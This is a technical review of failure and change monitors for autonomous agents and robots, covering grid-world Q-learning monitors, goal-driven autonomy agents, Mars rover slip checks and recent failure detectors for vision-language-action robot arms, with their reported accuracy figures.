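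In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP reached the chosen landing area every time. A version that ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23% of them, and a version that planned a recovery only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. The simulation assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds. In timing tests, two models that reasoned step by step took longer than that. The faster one averaged 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 averaged 18.9 seconds, so a real system would have needed a longer shared section or a quicker model.

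Some newer systems avoid waiting for a language model after a failure. Dong and colleagues describe one, AgentChord, that prepares recovery steps for anticipated failures before the task begins. Its monitors then select among these steps without calling the model again. On real robots, AgentChord completed disturbed tasks sooner than a system that did call the model. Failures that nobody anticipated may still require a new plan.

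The 2023 paper criticises designs that assume handing control to a person is always safe. The person has to be reachable, notice the alarm, understand the situation and take over in time. Until then, the system must stay safe on its own, as Cassini did during its long radio delay.

The next table applies these delays to the braking vehicle, assuming it keeps travelling at 10 metres per second until the decision arrives. A vehicle that slowed down while waiting, as AESOP's drone does, would need less room.

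| What makes the decision | Decision time | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic switch | 0.1 s | 11 m |
| Language model within AESOP's simulated limit | 1.5 s | 25 m |
| Faster of the two language models timed | 3.1 s | 41 m |
| Person who needs five seconds | 5 s | 60 m |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 18.9 s | 199 m |

### Detecting an error is not the same as correcting it

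Even a prompt and correct alarm may not improve the result. In *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025) examine the simplest correction, replacing a label that a classifier has probably got wrong. They prove that relabelling items as class B makes B labels less reliable, or at best leaves their reliability unchanged, if the relabelled items are no more likely to be B than the items already labelled B.

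Suppose a detector flags 100 cars that a classifier has labelled as Toyotas, but only 30 of them are Toyotas. Another 25 are Dodges, 25 are Fords and 20 are other makes. The detector is right 70% of the time, but relabelling all 100 cars as Dodges would reduce the number of correct labels from 30 to 25. Without further information, the system has no better label to use. It could discard the flagged labels, which would make the remaining Toyota labels more reliable but would also lose the 30 correct ones.

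The reverse can also happen. The language-model system in Shakarian's review is accurate overall despite its many false alarms. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment. A small language model, Phi-3, turns an algebra problem into equations, and a detector looks for warning signs such as overly complex equations or disagreement among ten attempts. If it finds any, the larger GPT-4o tries the problem again. The table compares several detectors.

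| Detector | Errors caught | Alarms that are right | Problems sent to GPT-4o | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0% | 75.2% |
| Complexity rules only | 60.2% | 76.1% | 19.8% | 86.0% |
| All rules | 74.7% | 48.8% | 38.3% | 87.7% |
| Flags every problem | 100% | 24.8% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 100% | 24.8% | 93.4% |

The less precise detector does better because it catches more errors and its false alarms do little harm. In a related test, GPT-4o corrected 75.7% of the wrong answers it received and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, a second attempt improves accuracy on average if more than about 9% of alarms are correct. This threshold follows from the 2006 rule, D × V > F × I, with a benefit of 0.757 for each correct alarm and a harm of 0.075 for each false one.

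The table also shows that the detector mainly saves money. GPT-4o reached 91.6% accuracy when it answered every problem alone, better than the combined system with any of the real detectors. Even with a perfect detector, 6.6% of the answers were wrong because GPT-4o could not correct every mistake that reached it. Accuracy also depended heavily on the corrector. At another setting of the detector, final accuracy was 85.7% when GPT-4o made the second attempt, but only 78.8% when Phi-3 corrected its own work.

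An agent can retry an algebra problem from the original question, but a robot that has dropped a glass cannot return to where it started. An alarm therefore helps the robot only if it comes while the robot is still holding the glass.

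## Does this monitoring help when a simulated world changes?

Monitoring has usually helped when a simulated world changes, but in most trials the people who built the monitor also chose the changes used to test it. Simulation lets researchers put the same agent through the same change with and without a monitor and compare the results. They have done this since 2006 in grid worlds, naval exercises and games based on Minecraft.

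### Two rewards on a grid

Anderson and colleagues tested their metacognitive loop on an agent that learns by trial and error, using a standard method called Q-learning. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 8 by 8 squares, with one reward in a corner and another in the opposite corner. After collecting a reward, it restarts from a random square. For every square and every move, it stores a number, Q, that estimates how much reward the move will eventually lead to. It corrects this number after each step:

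new Q = old Q + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best Q in the next square − old Q)

The factor of 0.9 makes distant rewards count for less. The agent usually chooses the move with the highest Q, but on 5% of steps it picks a move at random, so it keeps exploring.

The rewards changed abruptly after 10,000 steps, by which time the agent had a good policy. In one case, rewards of 19 and 21 swapped places, and in another, a reward of 10 swapped with a penalty of 10. Anderson and his co-authors tried 22 such changes and ran each one 20 times. They scored the agent over the next 10,000 steps by dividing its average reward per step by the best possible average. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10, the best possible average is 1.43, so an agent that earns 0.76 per step scores 0.53. An agent that makes some random moves cannot score 1.

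They also rated the size of each change:

size = T/16 + 3P + N

T is the number of squares where the best direction changes, P is the number of penalties that become rewards, and N is the number of rewards that become penalties. Swapping 19 and 21 has a size of 0, because the agent should still head for the same corner from every square. Swapping 10 and −10 reverses the best direction in all 64 squares and turns one penalty into a reward and one reward into a penalty, so its size is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

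The agent without a monitor adapted, since Q-learning never stops correcting its estimates, but it did worse after larger changes. The correlation between its score and the size of the change was −0.85. Some of this correlation is probably built into the scale for measuring change. The scale gives extra weight to penalties that become rewards, because a Q-learner avoids penalties and is slow to discover that one has gone.

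### Three monitors

The simple monitor checked whether each reward had its usual value. If this expectation failed three times in a row, the monitor discarded everything the agent had learned, and the agent started again.

The sensitive monitor also tracked how long the agent took to find a reward and how much it earned on average. It counted a failure if a reward had an unexpected value, if the agent took three times as long as expected to find one, or if average reward fell to 85% of the expected level. Three failures triggered the same restart. This monitor reacted sooner after large changes, but it also reacted to minor fluctuations. In some runs the agent went through three or four policies, although the world had changed only once.

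The sophisticated monitor gave each failure a seriousness score from 1 to 4 and added up the scores of three failures. If the total was above 7, the agent started again. Otherwise it kept its policy and temporarily made more random moves. Suppose a reward of 35 drops to 15. Each failure scores 3, because a valuable reward has lost more than a quarter of its value, and the total of 9 triggers a restart. If a reward drops from 21 to 19, each failure scores only 1. With a total of 3, the agent raises its share of random moves from 5% to 35%, then lowers it again over 2,000 steps. The monitor also waited 2,000 steps between responses to avoid overreacting.

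The table gives the average scores after the change. Two other versions used the sensitive monitor but raised the share of random moves to 80% instead of restarting.

| Version | Response after three failures | Average score | Compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 0.530 | – |
| Simple | Start again | 0.545 | +3% |
| Sensitive | Start again | 0.546 | +3% |
| Sensitive, fading exploration | 80% random moves, falling to 5% over 2,000 steps | 0.526 | −1% |
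| Sensitive, steady exploration | 80% random moves for 2,000 steps | 0.510 | −4% |
| Sophisticated | Start again or explore more, depending on seriousness | 0.567 | +7% |

The results behind these averages varied widely with the size of the change. The simple monitor helped a lot after large changes, when the old policy sent the agent to the wrong corner, but did slightly worse than no monitor after small ones. When 19 and 21 swapped places, for example, the agent discarded a policy that was still good and took some time to relearn it. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.79 with the simple monitor's score relative to no monitor.

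An agent with the sophisticated monitor did at least as well as one with no monitor after changes of every size, which supports the idea that an agent should assess a problem before responding. But after the largest changes, it sometimes did worse than an agent with the sensitive monitor, because it had seen too little of the altered grid to judge how serious the change was and explored when it should have started again.

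The ranking also depends on when the measurement stops. Over the last 2,000 steps, steady exploration scored 0.70, fading exploration 0.66, the sensitive monitor with restarts 0.64 and no monitor 0.60. The exploring agents gave up reward early and earned more later. They might have come out ahead in a longer run, but if the rewards had changed again after 2,000 steps, they would have given up the early reward without gaining much from exploring.

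The average gain of 7% is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work elsewhere. The rewards had fixed values, so an unexpected reward reliably signaled a change. Anderson and colleagues saw no reason in principle why their methods would fail with random rewards, but noise could have caused many more false alarms. They also designed the sensitive and sophisticated monitors to correct weaknesses they had found in the simple one, then tested all three on the same 22 changes. A fairer test of the final design would have used changes not used to develop it.

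On the other hand, Q-learning is a demanding comparison because it recovers without help. An agent whose policy is fixed after training will not recover until something intervenes, so a monitor could help it much more. Anderson and his co-authors make this argument, but their experiment did not include such an agent.

### A tank and a train dispatcher

The tank in the game Bolo that learned to shoot armoured gun emplacements and the dialogue system that dispatched trains, both described earlier, demonstrate the same loop. The dialogue system could also handle unknown words. When a user typed "Send the Metro to Boston", the original program could only reply that it was unable to process the request. The version with the loop identified "Metro" as the unknown word and asked what it meant. After the user explained that it meant the Metroliner, the program carried out the order.

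Anderson and colleagues call such a problem a barrier perturbation, because the agent cannot make progress until it deals with it. The demonstrations are therefore less informative than the grid experiment, since a stuck agent can hardly do worse and almost any sensible response looks like an improvement. The grid experiment ran each version 440 times, including cases in which the best response was to do very little. The tank and train examples show that the loop can solve particular problems, but not how often the tank would abandon a working plan or how often the dialogue system would bother users with unnecessary questions.

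### Which expectations are worth checking?

Dannenhauer and colleagues compared different kinds of expectation in two simulated worlds, with 1,000 random scenarios in each. In Marsworld, an agent makes a signal by activating enough beacons, flares and fires, any of which may fail once the agent has moved away. In Blockscraft, it builds a ten-block tower while unseen players add and remove blocks. The agent can see its immediate surroundings without penalty but is penalized for checking anything else.

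In the first trial, each agent stopped as soon as it believed it had reached its goal. Agents with informed expectations, which cover the results of their own past actions, achieved all their goals. Agents that checked everything they had seen did too, but they needed far more sensing. Agents that checked only the latest action, or nothing at all, failed to achieve most of their goals because they never detected failures affecting their earlier actions.

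In the second trial, every agent could check its goal before stopping and continue if something was missing. Every agent then achieved all its goals, even the agents with no expectations along the way. They differed in how much sensing they used, shown here as an average percentage of the maximum possible.

| Expectations checked | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
|---|---|---|
| None until the final check | 15.1% | 13.3% |
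| Immediate | 15.7% | 16.0% |
| Informed, after every action | 9.6% | 20.4% |
| Informed, after every 2nd action | 5.1% | 11.5% |
| Informed, after every 5th action | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Informed, after every 20th action | 7.3% | 8.1% |

A final check can therefore replace continuous monitoring when a failure does no lasting damage and the agent has time to repair it. In Blockscraft, the final check alone used less sensing on average than checking informed expectations after every action. But a few scenarios required very long repairs, and over all 1,000 scenarios the agent without expectations used more sensing in total. Checking every five actions worked best in both worlds. An agent in a new world would not know the best interval in advance, and it probably depends on how often things change.

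### Does it help to explain the failure?

In May 2005, NASA's Opportunity rover was crossing a dune on Mars when its operators noticed that it was moving less than expected. They could not see exactly what was wrong but inferred that it was stuck in loose soil and planned a way out. Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk (2012) use this case in *DISCOVERHISTORY* to introduce a program that makes similar inferences.

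Suppose a simulated rover drives east, expects to arrive in the next square and finds that it has not moved. The program searches for a history that would make the observation consistent with its model. It can add an unseen event, remove a wrongly predicted event, or change an assumption about the starting conditions. Here it removes the predicted arrival and assumes that a hidden pit in the starting square kept the rover from moving. The rover can then plan to dig itself out.

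One study compared an agent that explained each mismatch and made a new plan with an agent that only made a new plan. Each faced 25 random problems in each of two simulated worlds. Explanation raised the share of goals completed from 65.3% to 78.7% for rovers and from 52.5% to 76.0% for satellites with hidden malfunctions. When the rovers' world contained no hidden problems, both agents completed every goal. When each kind of hidden problem had a 30% chance of being in a square, the agent with explanations completed goals 50% more often. Both agents detected mismatches, so these figures measure what explanation adds to detection, not the value of monitoring as a whole.

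An agent that acts on an incorrect explanation can do worse than one that has no explanation. In *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents*, Zohreh Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019) compared three agents that collect wood in a world based on Minecraft and sometimes lose health without seeing why. The cause may be an arrow trap or a skeleton with a bow. The first agent chose an explanation, usually the skeleton, and kept acting on it. The second chose the same explanation but watched for evidence against it, and switched goals if it found any. The third ignored the damage and kept collecting wood.

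The agents ran 50 random problems at each of four difficulty levels. With no traps, the two agents that looked for explanations performed about equally well, since a skeleton was always the correct explanation for the damage. With traps, the agent that monitored its explanation did better than the one that stuck to its first explanation. With six traps, the agent that stuck to its first explanation did slightly worse than the one that ignored the damage, because it wasted time hunting skeletons while traps kept hurting it. An agent therefore needs expectations about its explanations as well as its actions. For example, if it attributes damage to a nearby skeleton, it should expect to find the skeleton when it looks.

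### ARTUE and the case for planning ahead

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced ARTUE, an agent that can change its goal after an unexpected event. Molineaux and his co-authors tested it in a US Navy training simulator. In one scenario, a ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm develops. ARTUE then has to seek shelter and rescue the crew of a sinking vessel. In the other two, the ship has to deal with a submarine. They concluded that every component of the system was necessary. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2013) extended the tests to a second simulation and found that ARTUE did better than an agent that planned only once, at the start.

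In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) object that removing a component shows only that this design needs it. An engine stops if its carburettor is taken out, but a car with fuel injection runs without one. Their alternative has no separate system for choosing goals. It controls a navy ship that protects four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines on a 7 by 7 grid. Before each move, the planner imagines 30 possible arrangements of the submarines, plans five steps ahead in each and chooses the move with the lowest average cost.

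Across 200 random worlds, this planner performed better than ships that followed a fixed patrol or moved to protect a cargo ship only after an attack. Much of the improvement remained even when the planner never updated its beliefs about where the submarines were. Preparing for several possibilities can therefore partly replace detecting surprises. But McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE on their grid, so they have shown only that another approach works on a similar problem. Their planner also needed a list of possibilities to plan for, and it had a reasonable, if inaccurate, model of how submarines behave.

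### How much did the designers know?

The agents in these trials did not know when a change would come or exactly what it would be, but their designers had usually told them what kinds of change were possible.

| Trial | What the designers supplied | What the agent had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Rules for judging changes in reward | When the rewards had changed, and how seriously |
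| Marsworld and Blockscraft | The effects that each action should have | Which results had come undone |
| Rovers and satellites | A model of every hidden event | Which events had happened, and where |
| Minecraft | Two possible causes of damage | Which cause was the real one |
| ARTUE | Rules linking situations to goals | Which situation had arisen |

The Q-learning monitors needed the least knowledge of this kind. They tracked only reward and time, and would have reacted the same way to a new wall that lengthened the route. Anderson and colleagues claim this advantage for monitoring performance, but they tested it only with altered rewards.

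Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) acknowledge in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* that ARTUE could not respond to situations for which nobody had written rules for choosing goals. Their version learned these rules by questioning an expert, whom they replaced with a program for the tests. It reached 90% of the original ARTUE's performance after 5 practice trials in a submarine hunt and 15 in the iceberg scenario, with an average of 26.9 and 11.2 questions respectively. The expert also had to correct mistakes after each trial, because an early wrong assumption could otherwise lead to catastrophic failure. The learning version required less programming but still relied on someone who knew the right goal.

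### Changes chosen by someone else

In a stricter test, outsiders change the world without telling the agent's designers what they will change. DARPA's research programme on this problem is SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). One popular setting is the video game Angry Birds, in which players fire birds from a slingshot at structures. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) examines how hard it is to detect changes in this game. The annual competition for programs that play Angry Birds also has a novelty track.

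In a review of earlier work, *NovelGym* (2024) describes HYDRA, an agent that plays Angry Birds using a general-purpose planner and a model of the game. This design can in principle handle unforeseen changes, because correcting the model also corrects the plans. *NovelGym* itself is a simulated world that makes it easy to introduce changes and test both planning and learning agents on them.

A change tests a monitor only if it surprises the agent as well as the designers. *NovPhy* (2023) evaluated eleven agents on novel versions of Angry Birds, including seven versions of agents that learn. Those seven were told when the novelty appeared, which would not happen in normal use. Their scores can show how well they adapted, but not whether they would have detected the change, how long that would have taken or how often they would have raised false alarms.

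WorldCloner, the agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023), has to detect the change itself. During training, it learns a policy and a set of rules that predict what each action will do in a given situation. It then stops learning and compares each prediction with the result. It raises an alarm if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if predictions from the same state fail on more than two consecutive visits. It then resumes learning and updates both its rules and its policy.

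Requiring two failures in a row works well when actions have predictable results. If a door that always opened is now locked, the agent will find out on its second attempt. In a noisier world, requiring only two failures could cause frequent false alarms. If a correct rule fails 5% of the time by chance, and the failures are independent, it will fail twice in a row about once in every 420 uses. Requiring three failures would reduce this to about once in 8,420 uses, but the agent would need one more failed attempt to detect a real change. Since WorldCloner responds by learning rather than by discarding its policy, a false alarm should do less harm than it did to the simple Q-learning agent.

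WorldCloner's rules require a world that can be described in symbols. The 2026 surgical-robot monitor by Huang and colleagues makes the same kind of comparison on camera images, so it does not need a symbolic description. But its developers had evidently anticipated at least one of the failures in its tests, the frozen camera.

A large prediction error can also occur either because the world has changed or because the model was never accurate in that situation. The difference hardly matters for WorldCloner, because more learning can correct the model in either case. It matters more for a robot that stops work after every alarm, since a poor model can make it stop when nothing has changed.

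## Does it work on physical robots?

Expectation monitoring works well on physical robots when designers can state a simple expectation and the robot can measure the result independently. Mars rovers use it to detect wheel slip. Robot arms that run on neural networks are harder to monitor because nobody specifies what each movement should achieve. In laboratory tests since 2024, monitors for these arms have often separated failed runs from successful ones, but their accuracy can fall sharply when the task, the scene or the policy changes.

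### Wheel slip on Mars

A rover can count how far its wheels have turned and use its cameras to measure how far it has moved. The camera method, called visual odometry, tracks rocks and other ground features from one image to the next. Engineers express the difference as slip:

slip = 1 − (distance measured by camera / distance implied by the wheels)

The rover measures slip by comparing the distance it expects to have moved, based on its wheel count, with the distance it observes through its cameras. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover 1 metre but the rover has moved only 10 cm, the slip is 90%. The vehicle at the fence lacked this check.

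Opportunity could make this comparison when it got stuck in 2005, but it was not doing so on that drive. Visual odometry was slow on the rover's processor, so its drivers usually saved it for difficult ground and relied on the wheel count elsewhere. The rover had covered about 40 metres of a planned 90-metre drive when its wheels began to slip. They kept turning, which dug the rover into the sand, and engineers needed more than five weeks to free it. Afterwards they had the rover check its slip at intervals on similar ground and stop if the slip was too high, so that it would not dig itself in as deeply.

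The camera measurement can also fail. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter estimated its speed over Mars by tracking ground features with a downward-facing camera. On its last flight, in January 2024, it flew over smooth sand ripples. NASA investigators concluded that the navigation software ran out of features to track about 20 seconds after take-off. The helicopter came down about 12 seconds later, probably moving sideways too fast, and its rotor blades broke. A slip check based on the same camera would have failed there too. Counting the tracked features could have given a warning, but the helicopter had no good fallback because its other sensors measured height, tilt and acceleration, not sideways speed.

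### What a monitor can compare on a robot arm

A neural-network policy for a robot arm usually plans a short sequence of movements, often 10 to 50. The robot carries out the first few, takes new camera images and plans again. A monitor can examine the plans, the images or the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output.

Much of the recent work starts from Sentinel, which Christopher Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024. Sentinel checks whether a robot policy's successive plans are consistent. These plans overlap in time, so a policy that planned to move the arm left over the next second should not suddenly plan to move it right. At each step, Sentinel uses a method called STAC to sample many possible plans and measure how much the overlapping parts disagree. This is a form of expectation monitoring, but the expectation concerns the policy's own decisions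 rather than the world, so a robot that sticks to a bad plan passes the check. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* explains that Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model that checks for a lack of progress. Neither part needs examples of failure. The tests included closing a box in simulation and tucking in a chair with a real robot.

A monitor can also compare the robot's actual progress with the progress expected by that point. This is expectation monitoring in the full sense, although the progress estimate may come from the same network that is failing.

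The surgical-robot monitor by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, predicts the camera image that should follow an action and compares it with the actual image. This is the closest equivalent of the rover's slip check. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) object in *VLA-FAIL* that such monitors need an extra trained model, and that they are noisy and take a lot of computation when they work on images.

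Several monitors look for current activations that differ from those in training or in successful runs. They detect unusual input but don't predict what an action will achieve. FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, is one of these. FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, combines such a check with a measure of confidence based on how much several plans for the same moment differ. *SAFE* instead trains a classifier on activations from both successful and failed runs, so it recognises situations that resemble earlier failures.

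Most of the trials report AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on an alarm threshold, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms in use.

### Checking progress against the clock

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, read a robot's progress from the activations of π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. For each moment t in a successful demonstration of length T, they calculate the fraction of the task remaining, 1 − t/T. They then fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that estimates this fraction. In use, the monitor compares the estimate with a schedule:

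score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t / average successful duration)

If a task normally takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Only a large enough positive score raises an alarm, so a robot that is ahead of schedule never triggers one.

**In simulation,** Bhardwaj and his co-authors trained the probe on 300 successful demonstrations of six tasks and tested it on 600 runs, half of which failed. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the monitor detected 19% of failures by halfway through the run, 54% by three-quarters of the way and 64% by the end. The average alarm came 60% of the way through the run. The probe takes about 0.03 milliseconds per reading, compared with 550 milliseconds for Robometer, a large video model that also estimates progress.

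The hardware experiments used a Franka arm for six tasks, with 20 runs of each, half of them failures. The start of each failure was marked by hand, and then both whole runs and individual moments were scored. The table gives the AUROC for individual moments.

| Task | Progress Probes | FAIL-Detect (activations) | *SAFE* (simpler version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
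| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Pick up one of two stacked spoons | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Move an open bag of sweets | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Move an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The probe did badly on the pouring task, where it tended to give normal moments higher scores than failed ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the activations may barely change because spilled beans cover only a small part of the image. The paper reports overall averages of 0.78 for Progress Probes and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, but the plain means of the six task scores are 0.72 and 0.76, so the ranking depends on how the results are combined. With only ten failures per task, none of these differences is very reliable. The hardware results also don't include detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate, which an operator would need.

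### Combining plans and activations

The VLA-FAIL monitor by Seligmann and colleagues raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold. The first is the average disagreement between consecutive plans, divided by the range of the planned movement because a 1 cm disagreement matters more when the arm is moving slowly. A robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, so the monitor smooths the score:

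new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest disagreement

After a lasting jump in disagreement, the score takes seven new plans to move halfway to its new level. This slow response reduces false alarms but delays correct ones.

The second score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the current activations are from the training average, relative to their normal variation in training. It needs no smoothing and usually reacts sooner. Using both scores covers more kinds of failure but can also raise more false alarms. If each score alone raised false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the two together could raise them in up to 10%.

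Seligmann and his co-authors tested the monitor on six real tasks with two policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, with roughly 80 evaluation runs per policy. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Task | X-VLA: plans | X-VLA: activations | X-VLA: both | π0.5: plans | π0.5: activations | π0.5: both |
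|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Seligmann and his co-authors conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The combination helps in the drawer task, where the plan check is weakest for X-VLA. But its unweighted average over all twelve pairings of task and policy is 0.86, compared with 0.89 for the plan check alone. In the kitchen task with π0.5, adding the activation check lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.74. A designer who knows that a policy fails by moving erratically may do better with the plan check alone.

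The combined monitor added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. The competing methods, including STAC, used 32 samples per step and were too slow to run live, so Seligmann and his co-authors evaluated them on recordings.

A larger problem was that STAC's performance depended on the policy it monitored. In their simulated tests, which altered the scenes of a standard set of tasks called LIBERO, STAC scored almost 1.00 with X-VLA, better than any other monitor, but 0.45 with π0.5, worse than any other. Some of the drop may reflect how often each policy fails, since alarms are less likely to be correct when failures are rare. But failure rates cannot explain the change in ranking, because all the monitors were tested on the same runs. Bhardwaj and his co-authors also tested STAC with π0.5 in simulation, and its AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance.

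### New tasks

A monitor for a general-purpose robot should work on tasks that the monitor was not trained on. Bhardwaj and his co-authors tested this by training each monitor on three of their six simulated tasks and testing it on the other three, for all 20 possible splits. The table compares the AUROC for whole runs in these tests with the AUROC when the monitors were trained on all six tasks.

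| Monitor | What it measures | Trained on all tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect (activations) | Unusual activations | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| FAIL-Detect (images) | Unusual images | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| FIPER, first part | Unusual images | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| FIPER, second part | Spread among plans | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| *SAFE* (simpler version) | Resemblance to past failures | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| *SAFE* (with memory) | Resemblance to past failures | 0.92 | 0.86 |
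| Progress Probes | Delay against the schedule | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The detectors of unusual input lost most of their value on new tasks, because they flag a new task as unusual whether the robot is succeeding or failing. Being behind schedule means much the same in every task, which probably explains why Progress Probes kept working. An operator still needs to know roughly how long a new task should take. If a task normally takes 40 seconds and the monitor is set for 20, a robot that is doing well will appear to be far behind.

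On the real arm, Progress Probes averaged 0.81 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect's activation score and 0.60 for the simpler version of *SAFE*. Oddly, the probe scored 0.84 at pouring beans when it had not trained on that task, but 0.26 when it had. With so few runs, this difference may be due more to unstable measurement than to the monitor.

The policy had trained on all of these tasks, although the monitors had not. The results therefore show that a monitor can, without retraining, cover more of the tasks that a policy can already do. These results don't establish whether it would detect a task that the policy cannot do, where the policy's activations may no longer represent progress correctly.

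### New objects, scenes and camera views

When the scene changes, a monitor's scores may stop separating failures from successes, or they may all shift so that the old threshold no longer fits. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) measured both effects.

Their own monitor tests how firmly training has determined the policy's output. It makes four copies of the network with small random changes to the weights and gives each the same images and instruction as the original. The score rises if the planned movements differ widely. This method checks confidence rather than monitoring expectations, because it never compares a prediction with what happens.

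Lee and Har used 50 successful runs in normal conditions to set a conformal threshold, aiming for false alarms in 5% of such runs. They then applied it unchanged to 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, altered scenes or objects of a different colour, texture or size. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold.

| Monitor | AUROC | Balanced accuracy with the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
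| Distance from clusters of normal activations | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| FIPER, unusual activations | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| FIPER, spread among plans | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Variance among sampled plans | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Disagreement among altered copies | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Detectors of unusual input can be unreliable when the scene is altered. In one group of such tasks, the robot succeeded in 76% of runs, but both activation detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.51. In the failures they flagged, the alarm came less than 4% of the way through the run. The altered scene apparently set off the alarm before the robot had done anything wrong, and would have done so in successful runs too.

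In another altered scene, the activation-cluster detector had an AUROC of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.68. Its scores separated successes from failures very well, so a new threshold could have fixed most of the problem. But setting that threshold would have required successful runs in the new scene, which a robot entering it for the first time does not have.

Lee and Har repeated the test on a real arm that put a cup in a box. They calibrated the monitors on 20 successful runs with a green cup, then tested them on 50 runs with a black cup, 20 of which failed. FIPER's check for unusual activations did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.91, although it was one of the weakest methods in simulation. The altered copies scored 0.83 and raised their alarms earlier, on average 51% of the way through the run instead of 60%. With only one task and one changed object, unusual activations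 may simply have coincided with failure more often, and a household robot encounters far more harmless novelty.

The real test also showed that a monitor's settings may not transfer from simulation to hardware. The size of the random changes to the network was 0.6 in simulation, but on the real arm the AUROC fell to 0.40 at a size of only 0.3. Lee and Har chose 0.1 after testing several values on 30 separate runs, ten of them failures, so they used examples of failure to choose the setting even though the method requires no training.

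A failure monitor for OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, was much less accurate under one kind of camera change than another. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) made 100 simulated runs in each of several conditions, 20 for each of five tasks. They trained a linear probe to recognise activations from the steps just before a failure. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs in that condition, the probe separated the last 15 steps before failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.97. When the image was shifted from side to side, the same probe's AUROC was 0.69. A change of colour caused no failures, so it could not test the monitor.

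Even the figure of 0.97 is probably too favourable, because the training and test runs began from identical positions. The monitor also did not work as a usable alarm. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores, it raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run in normal conditions. Some of these may have been correct, since OpenVLA often failed in those conditions too. But the calibration method also makes repeated alarms likely. A run contains hundreds of steps, so a threshold that only one step in 20 exceeds can still be crossed in nearly every run. The conformal methods described earlier avoid this by setting the threshold from the highest score in each run.

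Rajaprakash and colleagues come closest to testing the mixture of changes that a robot would meet in use. Their real test combined new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions, so it does not show how much each change mattered. For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, they had only 23 successful and 53 failed real runs for training the monitor, even after adding runs with deliberate changes. Training the monitor in simulation and using real runs only to set its threshold worked better than using real runs for both. Varying the images and instructions together also helped in simulation. For OpenVLA, it raised F1, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct, from 0.92 with altered images alone to 0.96.

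### Does it help to train on failures?

Training on failed runs can help a monitor, but how much depends on how the training uses them. Bhardwaj and his co-authors gave *SAFE* 300 failed runs in addition to the 300 successful ones that Progress Probes used. This gave *SAFE* a small advantage on familiar simulated tasks (an AUROC of 0.93 versus 0.91) but none on unseen tasks. Robometer gained more, rising from 0.78 to 0.92 after additional training on successes and failures from the test tasks, although the successes may account for part of the improvement.

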